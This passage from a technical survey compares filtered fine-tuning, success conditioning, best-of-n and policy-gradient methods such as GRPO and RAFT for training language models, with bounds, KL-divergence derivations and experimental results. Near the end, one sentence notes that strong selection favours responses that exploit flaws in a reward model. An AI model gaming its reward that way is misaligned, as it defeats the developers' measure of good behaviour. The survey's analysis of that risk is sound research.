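Filtered fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples has an objective of its own, which is a lower bound on the success rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for language models, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the proof. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the samples and $p_0$ its success rate. The success rate of a new model $\pi$ is

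$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,r(y)\right]\;\ge\;p_0\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

The equality corrects for sampling from the old model. The inequality uses $u\ge 1+\log u$, with $u=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Since $\pi_0$ is fixed, the only way to raise the right side is to raise the average log probability of the kept responses, which is what filtered fine-tuning does. The two sides are equal when the new model matches the old one, and the gap between them can grow as the new model changes.

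In the train example with the checker, the bound and the true success rate both start at 0.40. Ideal filtering makes each correct response 2.5 times as likely, which raises the bound to 0.4 × (1 + log 2.5), or about 0.77, and the true rate to 1. If the model had started with a success rate of 1%, ideal filtering would still raise the true rate to 1, but the bound would reach only 0.056. A loose bound is therefore not evidence that filtering has failed.

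The looseness does matter when some successes are better than others. When the person is in a hurry, the bound reaches its maximum of about 0.50 at the filtered policy, where she approves 58% of responses. More training on the same samples cannot improve on that policy. A policy gradient with fresh samples would continue towards always writing response D, which she approves 90% of the time.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each kept response a weight of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, so that responses the model has made more likely count for more. If the weights are exact and held constant during each step, each update is the REINFORCE step for the current model, estimated from old samples. But a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the model has made each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 145, and a few such responses could dominate the training.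 In its tests of the method, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore keeps the weights between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report that their method is competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) describes the same problem for responses written by someone else. If the model would produce a particular demonstration once in a thousand samples, REINFORCE would train on it about that often, but fine-tuning trains on it in every pass. Fine-tuning thus acts like a policy gradient with an extra weight of $1/\pi(y)$. This weight disappears when the model trains on its own fresh samples, because unlikely responses rarely appear among them.

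Wu and colleagues cancel the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical solutions, its average score rose by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The correction works less well where the model has to learn new facts. Zhu and colleagues found that training on 10,000 medical questions with the correction lowered a model's average score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the score to 42.0. These experiments used other people's solutions, so they are better evidence about imitating a teacher than about a model that trains on its own successes.

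*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why old failures are more dangerous to train on than old successes. When a model trains on fresh samples, a failure that has become very unlikely rarely appears again, so training stops pushing its probability down. In a fixed dataset the failure remains, and training can keep improving its objective by lowering the failure's log probability without limit, until the model breaks down. Filtering out failures avoids this because the filtered objective has a maximum, but it also keeps the model closer to the one that generated the samples and limits progress before the next round.

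The method of Le Roux and colleagues trains on successes as filtered fine-tuning does, but reduces the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to generate it. A failure that is now a tenth as likely counts a tenth as much. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on school mathematics without fresh samples. REINFORCE without this reweighting of failures made the model much worse as training went on, PPO stopped improving, and the new method did best. With old samples, the choice of baseline affects the result as well as the noise in the gradient, because a positive baseline pushes the model away from the one that generated the data and a negative baseline pulls it back.

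### Small gaps with fresh samples

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods with frequent resampling. In each iteration, the current model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 prompts drawn from about 860,000 mathematics problems. Their filtered method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), trained the model only on correct responses. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests.

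| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain filtering achieved most of GRPO's improvement. RAFT++ adds a correction for samples that go out of date within an iteration. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and clips this ratio to limit the token's effect on the update. The correction closed nearly all the remaining gap to GRPO for Qwen and about two thirds of it for Llama. Weighting without clipping gave worse results than plain filtering.

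RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the same pattern in their string-replacement puzzles. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in the model's responses. Entropy, a measure of that variety, fell much faster when the model trained without failed samples, so the model explored fewer ways to solve a problem. When they raised the limit on how much a token's probability could rise, variety lasted longer and RAFT++ did better late in training.

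The average first step is the same with or without a baseline, so the faster loss of variety must come from noise or from later steps. One likely cause is prompts that the model already answers correctly every time. GRPO does not train on these prompts, while filtered fine-tuning trains on every response to them. Suppose the model has two equally good ways to solve such a problem and happens to use the first in three of four samples. Training then makes the first more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more of it. The direction of this drift is random, but over many batches the model can settle on one method.

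Training on wrong answers did not always help. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 did worse than RAFT++ on both models, and on Llama it did worse than plain filtering. When a prompt's four answers are all wrong, this version of REINFORCE makes all four less likely but gives the model no example of a right one. Dropping such prompts produced the largest improvement in the Llama tests. Also dropping prompts with only right answers gives Reinforce-Rej, which matched GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores prompts where every response fails. But subtracting each prompt's average reward also cancels the effect of those prompts, and when they tried this alone, it did not improve the reward. Ignoring those prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

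In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that GRPO for language models amounts to repeated filtered fine-tuning. In the usual set-up, the state is the text so far, and every token in a response receives the same advantage. They argue that writing a response is therefore equivalent to choosing one item from a very large set, with no need to assign credit to individual steps. If the model has barely changed since the responses were sampled, GRPO becomes ordinary next-token training with a positive weight on right responses and a negative weight on wrong ones. When two of eight responses are right, for example, each right one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

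This simplified method reportedly matched GRPO on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The result supports the view that GRPO is a weighted form of supervised learning on fresh samples. It doesn't show that failures can be left out of training, because this version of filtering trains on both successes and failures.

### A large gap with one batch of samples

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested a filter closer to the usual one. The method samples once from the original model, keeps the correct responses and trains on them several times. The model had to follow instructions about a range of integers. In one problem, it starts with the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones and then those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and reports the median, which is 652. Every problem has a single integer answer, so a program can check it exactly.

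Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 33 easy problems, 33 of medium difficulty and 34 hard ones, which the model solved at most once in eight attempts. The curated set was the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model had solved one to seven times, because GRPO gets a training signal only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

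For filtering, the original model generated 192 responses to each prompt. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each set and kept the best. GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work, with 300 steps of 64 fresh responses each. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods had 19,200 responses to the same prompts. Both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

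| Training prompts | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The original model scored 67.3%, so a single round of filtering hardly changed its accuracy. When the model sampled its answers at random instead, filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, and GRPO raised it to between 70% and 77%. But a GRPO control that rewarded only the answer format reached 60.3%, so most of the improvement from filtering may have come from formatting. With random rewards, GRPO made the model worse.

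GRPO's advantage was largest on hard problems. The original model solved 29.0% of them, the filtered models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. Filtered fine-tuning on the mixed set used few hard examples. Chaudhry pooled all the successes without a limit per prompt, and the hard prompts, which made up 34% of the set, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses (7.5%).

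Chaudhry predicted that training only on the curated prompts would give filtering most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, the filtered model scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set, although rerunning the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. GRPO also gained nothing from curation, as expected if uninformative prompts already have no effect on its training. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61–70% of its groups had eight identical rewards and therefore had no effect on the model.

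Sampling again helped filtering somewhat. With three rounds on the curated prompts and 64 responses per prompt in each round, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. The three rounds also involved more training steps and more examples than the single round, so fresh samples may not account for the whole gain.

The models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, which counted as failure. GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points if all the cut-off answers from the filtered fine-tuning models had been right and all those from the GRPO models wrong. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from that set. Samineni and colleagues argue that the usual GRPO formula encourages long answers by spreading credit evenly over a response's tokens.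 Chaudhry used a version that does not divide by response length, but the answers still became longer.

The experiment covers one artificial task and one model, with three runs per method. The three filtered runs on each set shared the same original samples, so they understate how much the results could vary. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison in advance but added the other two comparisons and the three-round test after seeing the first results. He concludes that GRPO beat this particular filtering recipe, not filtering in general.

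### Which differences explain the gaps

The studies differ most obviously in how often the model produces new samples. Xiong and colleagues generated them in every iteration, and their filter almost matched GRPO, while Chaudhry's filter fell behind with new samples generated only once or three times. Old samples also explain most of the smaller gap between plain RAFT and GRPO, since correcting for them nearly closed it. But Xiong and colleagues also had thousands of times as many prompts, which gives a model less opportunity to memorise particular solutions. Chaudhry's model was trained for four to eight passes over the responses to at most 100 prompts.

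The shortage of hard examples probably hurt Chaudhry's filter on the mixed set, but it cannot explain the whole gap. On the easy set, every prompt had a high success rate in the first eight attempts, so pooling could not have skewed the data much, yet GRPO still led by 8.4 points. The learning rate does not explain that lead either, since both methods used the same one on the easy and mixed sets. The remaining possible explanations are GRPO's use of fresh and failed samples, the weights it gives them, and the filter's repeated passes over old successes. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of successes per prompt, which might help on the mixed set but would probably do little on the easy set.

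The comparison between RAFT++ and Reinforce-Rej comes closest to testing the effect of failed samples alone. Both used fresh samples with the same correction, but only Reinforce-Rej trained against wrong answers. It scored 0.3 points higher on Qwen and 0.9 higher on Llama. Reinforce-Rej also ignores prompts that the model always answers correctly, so the difference can't be attributed to failed samples alone. Failed samples may matter more in longer training, because filtered training slows as the model's answers lose variety.

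Chaudhry also cites Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), who tested the two halves of the training signal separately. Rewarding right answers alone improved the first attempt but reduced the share of problems solved in many attempts. Penalising wrong answers alone often did as well as GRPO. This supports the idea that penalising failures preserves variety, since making one wrong answer less likely leaves all the other answers possible.

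None of these studies uses the same set of prompts throughout while varying the age of the samples, the use of failures, the weights and the number of passes one at a time. A direct test would run Chaudhry's task with a filter that draws new samples at every step, then add failures, and then change the weights. Fresh samples in every round may not be enough for harder skills, since the filter of Yuan and colleagues had them and still fell far behind a policy gradient on nested functions.

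### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the original model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and counting the problems it solves at least once.

Chaudhry's results favour the second view. On 100 of the test problems, the original model solved 80.3% within eight attempts and the models trained with GRPO solved 87.4–92.7%. Within 64 attempts, however, the original model solved the most, at 98.0%, compared with 95.7–96.7% for the GRPO models and 94.0–96.3% for the single-round filtered models. Chaudhry cites Yue and colleagues (2025) as reporting the same finding elsewhere. Samineni and colleagues argue similarly from theory that GRPO searches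 among solutions the original model can already produce and trains the model to prefer them.

The original model was already at 98%, however, so no method had much room to solve new problems. The number of attempts also matters, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of solving it within 64 attempts rises from about 6% to almost 100%. This would probably look like a new ability in a test with 64 attempts, but a test with 10,000 attempts would show no difference.

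Other experiments had more room for improvement. After GRPO, Zhu and Han's model could solve about a quarter of the competition problems it had failed before, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model invented valid shortcuts that it reused on later puzzles. Both models trained on many problems, including some they could already solve, and what they learned there carried over to the others. Filtered fine-tuning can in principle do the same, since it needs only occasional successes to start, although the shortcuts it produced in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment were mostly invalid.

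## How much optimization one round and many rounds apply

One round of ideal filtering can change a model a lot or barely at all, depending on how much the chance of success varies among its responses. Repeating ideal filtering eventually leads to the best policy, but this can take anywhere from one round to hundreds. Real training usually gains less reward than the ideal calculation predicts, but it may change the model more than predicted.

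"Optimization" can refer to selection (how small a share of the samples the filter keeps), policy change (how far the model's probabilities move), or improvement (how much the average reward rises). A filter that tosses a coin for each response discards half of them, which is one bit of selection. The half it keeps has the same distribution as the original set, so training on it changes neither the policy nor the average reward.

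### Policy change with a pass-or-fail grader

The usual measure of policy change is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

We take the log of how many times more likely each response $y$ from the new model has become, then average over those responses. The result is in bits if the logs are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logs. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

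Suppose a fixed grader passes a share $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt. Ideal filtering multiplies the probability of every passing response by $1/p$ and removes the others. The ratio of new to old probability is then $1/p$ for every response the new model writes, so the KL divergence is exactly $\log(1/p)$.

| Success rate before filtering | Policy change | Rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|
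| 90% | 0.15 bits | 10 points |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50 points |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 90 points |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 99 points |

No other policy can pass every time with a smaller change. If $\pi$ always passes and $\pi_+$ is the filtered policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac1p+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_+)$$

and the last term is never negative. A policy gradient that reaches a perfect score on a prompt must therefore move the model at least as far as ideal filtering does. In the train example with the checker, ideal filtering moves the model by 1.3 bits and keeps both correct responses. A model that always wrote response D would also pass every time, but it would have moved by 3.3 bits.

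Developers often limit how much policy gradient training changes a model by subtracting a penalty, $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, from the average reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering also maximizes an average reward minus a KL penalty, but with a reward proportional to the log of a response's chance of acceptance. The paper's experiments use image and molecule generators, but the result holds for any model that produces samples. For a pass-or-fail filter, the implied reward is zero for a pass and minus infinity for a failure. With rewards of 1 and 0 instead, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward still fails sometimes. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, this policy passes 45% of the time with $\alpha=0.5$ and 99.96% of the time with $\alpha=0.1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the policy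 approaches the one produced by filtering.

When a grader is inconsistent, some of the selection does not change the policy. The person in a hurry approves 40% of responses, so keeping only those applies 1.32 bits of selection, the same as with the checker. But the policy moves by only 0.36 bits. The other 0.96 bits come from selecting occasions when she happened to be generous, which the model cannot reproduce.

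The overall pass rate is also a poor measure of how much the policy changes when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model passes half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The change calculated from its overall pass rate of 45.5% is 1.1 bits, but the true average over prompts is 3.4 bits, nearly all of it from the hard half.

### Policy change with best-of-n

For best-of-n with finely graded scores, the standard formula for the KL divergence, in nats, is

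$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation replaces each response's score with its rank $u$, the share of the model's responses that score lower. For the original model, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over that density gives the formula, which equals 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits, for $n=16$.

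The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that the model practically never writes the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though several papers had treated it as exact. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. This limit is $480\delta$ for $n=16* but about 34 million times $\delta$ for $n=4096$, so a model's responses must be much more varied to guarantee that the formula is accurate at large $n$.

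The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

Pass-or-fail grades violate the no-ties assumption in the same way. The table compares ideal filtering with best-of-16 when the program breaks ties at random and has no minimum standard.

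| Success rate before | Change with ideal filtering | Change with best-of-16 | Success rate with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits | almost 100% |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 2.0 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.4 bits | 15% |

On the hardest prompt, best-of-16 usually has only failures to choose from.

Moving a policy much further from the original model can add little to its win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the original model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. This limit is 80% for $n=4$, 94% for $n=16$ and 99.98% for $n=4096$. Going from $n=16$ to $n=4096$ quadruples the KL divergence, to 7.32 nats, but raises the maximum win rate by less than six percentage points. The average score could still rise substantially if the very best responses score far above the rest.

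KL divergence also depends on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n-1-\log n$ for the average over the old model's responses rather than the new model's. For best-of-16, this bound is 12.2 nats instead of 1.84. The reversed measure heavily penalises removing responses, and it is infinite for an ideal filter that removes all failures.

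### The optimization problem that filtering solves

Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, even though filtering involves no explicit search for a better policy. That is, it finds the largest improvement possible within a limited change of policy. The data determine that limit, whereas developers set it by hand in PPO, which belongs to the same family of methods.

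The objective is a first-order estimate of the improvement. For each situation the old policy visits, it measures how much better the new policy's next action would be if the old policy then took over again. It does not account for the different situations the new policy would visit.

Russo measures the change in policy by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

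The trust-region problem adds this up over situations, giving more weight to those that successful attempts visit often.

The limit on the total change comes from what Russo calls action-influence:

$$I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of }Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

$Q$ and $V$ are the chances of success from the success-conditioning formula, and the standard deviation is over the behaviour policy's choice of action. Action-influence is zero if every action is equally likely to lead to success, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action. It is large when the policy's random choices strongly affect the chance of success.

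The proof is short. Let $x$ be the relative change in an action's probability, $\pi/\pi_0-1$, and let $y$ be its relative advantage, $(Q-V)/V$. Up to a constant factor, the estimated improvement is the average of $xy$, and the constraint is that the average of $x^2$ cannot exceed the average of $y^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[xy]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[y^2]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[y^2]$$

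Success conditioning multiplies each action's probability by $Q/V$, so $x$ equals $y$ for every action. It therefore reaches the upper limit for policies that satisfy the constraint.

The same substitution shows that three quantities are equal in every situation:

$$\frac{\sum_a\pi_+(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-V(s)}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=I(s)$$

The relative improvement from the next action, the change in policy and the action-influence all equal the average of $y^2$. For the person in a hurry, the relative advantages of the four responses are −0.75, 0.5, 0.125 and 1.25. The average of their squares, weighted by the old probabilities, is 0.46. Her approval rate should therefore rise by 46%, and it does, from 40% to 58.4%.

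In a task with many steps, the left side covers only one step, and Russo shows that the full improvement from each situation is at least as large. It can be much larger, as in the earlier twenty-step problem, where the model gets each step right half the time. The action-influence there is 1 at every step on the correct path. Adding up the steps gives a first-order estimate of 20 times the original success rate, but ideal filtering raises the success rate about a millionfold. KL divergence adds up exactly in this case, at one bit per step and 20 bits in total, so a modest change at each step can be a very large change to the whole response.

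Russo describes success conditioning as conservative because the chi-squared measure penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. If an action has a probability of one in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets that probability rise to about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 nat lets it rise to about 9.5%. But success conditioning has no fixed limit. If that action is the only one that ever succeeds, the action-influence is about a million and one ideal round raises the action's probability to 100%. The method is conservative in the sense that it changes the policy only as much as the improvement justifies, which can still be a drastic change.

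The identity also suggests a diagnostic that needs no new samples or grades. A developer can run both models on held-out successful attempts and calculate the chi-squared divergence between their full next-token distributions. For an ideally trained model, this gives the first-order improvement. A real model may also have changed in ways that do not help, such as by memorising its training examples, and the diagnostic would count those changes too. Russo leaves its usefulness in realistic training as an open question.

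### Two nearly equal actions

In Russo's earlier example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one ideal round achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. The filter discards half the attempts, which is one bit of selection. But the action-influence is only $(0.005/0.5)^2=0.0001$, so the better action's share rises from 50% to only 50.5%, and the policy changes by a KL divergence of about 0.00007 bits.

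Each further ideal round multiplies the odds of the better action by $0.505/0.495$, or about 1.02. Reaching a share of 90% means raising the odds from 1 to 9, which takes

$$\frac{\log 9}{\log(0.505/0.495)}\approx 110\text{ rounds}$$

The success rate is then 50.4%, which is 80% of the way from the starting rate to the best possible rate. The better action takes about 230 rounds to reach a share of 99%. Comparing the two actions directly would be much simpler. Trying each about 8,200 times and choosing the one with more successes would identify the better action 90% of the time.

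Chance can also outweigh such a small advantage. Suppose each round keeps eight successes and the new policy copies their proportions exactly. The shares of the two actions then drift like those of two gene variants in a small population. Under the standard approximation from population genetics, the better action has a 54% chance of eventually replacing the other. With 100 successes per round, its chance is about 88%. A language model can do better if it learns the same preference from many prompts at once.

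### When imitating outcomes makes a policy worse

Russo's guarantee seems to conflict with *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), which proves that, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, imitating relabelled outcomes can make a policy worse and repeating the procedure can make it worse still. The paper studies agents that learn to reach many goals. After each attempt, the method labels the agent's actions with the outcome that followed, even if the agent was pursuing a different goal, and trains the agent to take those actions when given that outcome as its goal.

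Suppose the courier serves two customers, Ash and Birch, equally often, and chooses between two streets. The left street gets her to Ash 60% of the time and to Birch 40% of the time, and the right street does the reverse. She already goes left on 90% of her trips for Ash and right on 90% of her trips for Birch, so she reaches the intended customer 58% of the time.

We pool all her walks and label each with the customer she reached. Half of the walks went left, and 60% of the walks that ended at Ash went left. A learner that imitates these labeled walks goes left only 60% of the time when sent to Ash, and its success rate falls to 52%.

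Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the method into two steps. Pooling averages the policies for different goals, and imitation then makes successful actions more likely. The second step always helps, but in the courier's case, averaging lowers the chance of reaching Ash from 58% to 50%, and imitation raises it only to 52%. In their own example with two tasks, the two steps together lowered the reward by about 13%.

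Russo's theorem compares the new policy with the one that produced the data, for a single definition of success. If the learner imitates only trips on which the courier tried to reach Ash and succeeded, it goes left 93% of the time and its success rate rises to 58.6%. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise show that collecting new data for only one desired outcome removes the averaging and restores the guarantee.

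For several goals, the researchers propose also learning the averaged policy and dividing the relabelled imitation policy by it. On the trips to Ash, relabelled imitation goes left 60% of the time and the averaged policy 50%, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for going right is 0.8. Multiplying the courier's original probabilities of 90% for left and 10% for right by these ratios and rescaling gives 93% for left again. On a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers made the actions unbalanced and 62% when they made the goals unbalanced.

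Ordinary filtering of language model responses avoids the problem because the prompt is part of the situation, so the filter does not reuse a failed answer to one question as a good answer to another. The problem could return with reward tokens if developers sampled responses at several requested reward levels and then pooled them.

Pooling samples from different rounds has a milder version of the same effect. *Quark*, the reward-token method, does this, so its behaviour policy is a mixture of all the earlier models. In the earlier example, the good action succeeds 90% of the time, the bad one succeeds 10% of the time, and the good action starts with a share of 10%. Three ideal rounds raise that share to 50%, 90% and 99% if each round uses only fresh samples, and to 50%, 79% and 89% if each also reuses the attempts from all earlier rounds.

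### Convergence over many rounds

Each ideal round produces a policy at least as good as the last, but that alone doesn't rule out improvement leveling off below the best policy. Russo left open whether this happens. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy could take. Their proof also covers graded rewards and tasks where the agent earns rewards along the way.

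After $k$ rounds, the probability of an action is

$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{Q_j(s,a)}{V_j(s)}$$

where $Q_j$ and $V_j$ are the values under the policy from round $j$. These values never fall and cannot exceed the best achievable ones, so they approach a limit. Suppose that in the limit some available action were still better than the policy's average. Its ratio $Q_j/V_j$ would stay above 1 by a fixed margin, and its probability would keep growing until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. In the limit, then, no available action beats the policy's average in any situation. For well-behaved tasks, that condition identifies the best policy.

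An action that starts with zero probability stays there, and the method cannot improve the policy in situations from which the first policy never earns any reward. Language models give every token some probability, so the theorem guarantees the best possible policy. In practice, though, a response that is never sampled contributes no more to training than one with zero probability.

Brun and Sun also bound the number of rounds. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of rounds no larger than the smaller of

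$$\frac{\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}}{\log E}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}$$

$D$ is the initial probability of the best action, and $E$ is the ratio of the best reward to the second best. For the two nearly equal actions, the first expression guarantees an error of at most 0.001 after 346 rounds, and the second guarantees it after 694. The error actually falls to that level after 110 rounds.

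For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds applies only when later rewards count for less, and it can be extremely loose. It grows as $1/\varepsilon^{q}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $q$ depends on the task. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the first policy always has an action worth at least half the maximum value, their general formula gives a $q$ of about 98, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about $2^{98}$. Brun and Sun stress that these are worst cases and that typical tasks may need far fewer rounds. The bound for standard dynamic programming methods is much better, growing only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

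A single text response has no discount, but the single-decision result applies if we treat the whole response as one decision. With a reliable checker, the second-best reward is zero, so one round is enough. The person in a hurry approves the best response 90% of the time and the second best 60% of the time, so $E=1.5$. Ten ideal rounds would raise the probability of the best response from 10% to 95%, the same result as a guidance weight of 10.

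### Repeated best-of-n

Repeating best-of-n compounds the selection. If each of 16 candidates is already the best of 16 responses, the best of those candidates is the best of 256. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state in *BOND* that $M$ ideal rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-$n^M$.

| Ideal rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent single round | KL divergence (upper bound) | Maximum win rate against the original model |
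|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
| 2 | best-of-256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6% |
| 3 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 nats | 99.98% |

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can at best match best-of-n sampling from the starting model. Three rounds with $n=16$ use 48 samples per training example in total, while one round would need 4,096 to apply the same amount of optimization. Multiple rounds need fewer samples because each round after the first samples from a model already trained on the earlier selections. With $n=2$, the same amount of optimization would take 12 rounds.

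These figures hold only if the scores keep distinguishing between good responses. With pass-or-fail grades from a reliable checker, every response passes after one ideal round, so the second round filters out nothing and the KL divergence stays at $\log(1/p)$.

### Why real training departs from these figures

A shortfall in each round also compounds. If training on best-of-16 samples had only the effect of best-of-4, three rounds would be equivalent to best-of-64 instead of best-of-4,096, and the KL divergence would be at most 3.2 nats instead of 7.3.

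Sessa and colleagues found such a shortfall when they trained a small T5 model to summarise news articles. They tried three ways of matching the best-of-8 policy. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-8 samples, which tends to spread probability widely to cover every good response. The second was a policy gradient that pushes the model's own responses towards the best-of-8 policy, and the third combined the two. When ranked among the original model's responses, the responses from plain fine-tuning placed lower than those from the other two methods.

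Developers avoid a very large $n$ because sampling takes too much compute, small errors in the estimated ranks have larger effects, and strong selection eventually favours responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

Some developers deliberately stop training before the model fully fits its target. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a teacher model on a batch of samples and then a student on the teacher's outputs, which reduces the KL divergence. For repeated training of Qwen3-4B, the researchers recommend ten student steps per batch, instead of the 16 or 32 they used in single-batch tests. With fewer steps, the student did not fully match its teacher in the first batch, but results were better in the long run. Steady improvement was difficult when they trained repeatedly without the student stage.

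A poor fit can also change the model more than the ideal calculation predicts. Suppose a model passes a hard prompt 1% of the time. Ideal filtering would move it by 6.6 bits and leave it with many different correct responses. If the filter keeps only one correct response $y$ and the model memorises it, the change is $\log(1/\pi_0(y))$, or about 161 bits for a 500-token response with a typical token probability of 0.8. The success rate on the prompt is the same in both cases, so the extra 154 bits don't improve it and may harm the model's answers elsewhere.

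### Comparison with policy gradient training

Policy gradient training has no natural stopping point equivalent to the filtered policy. PPO and GRPO limit how much each update can raise or lower a token's probability, but small changes can accumulate over hundreds of updates. A KL penalty restrains the total change, but many recent developers leave it out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets it to zero in its GRPO experiments, citing earlier evidence that this can improve performance. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty mainly protects a learned reward model from unfamiliar text, so it may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers.

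Several experiments suggest that policy gradients use more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which best-of-n matched or beat the win rates of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at a given divergence. At least one of those studies used the standard formula, which can overstate the divergence of best-of-n but not understate it. These comparisons applied best-of-n by choosing among samples at the time of use, and a model trained to imitate it may lose some of the advantage. Sessa and colleagues still found an advantage after training, with their combined method giving Gemma models more reward than standard reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence.

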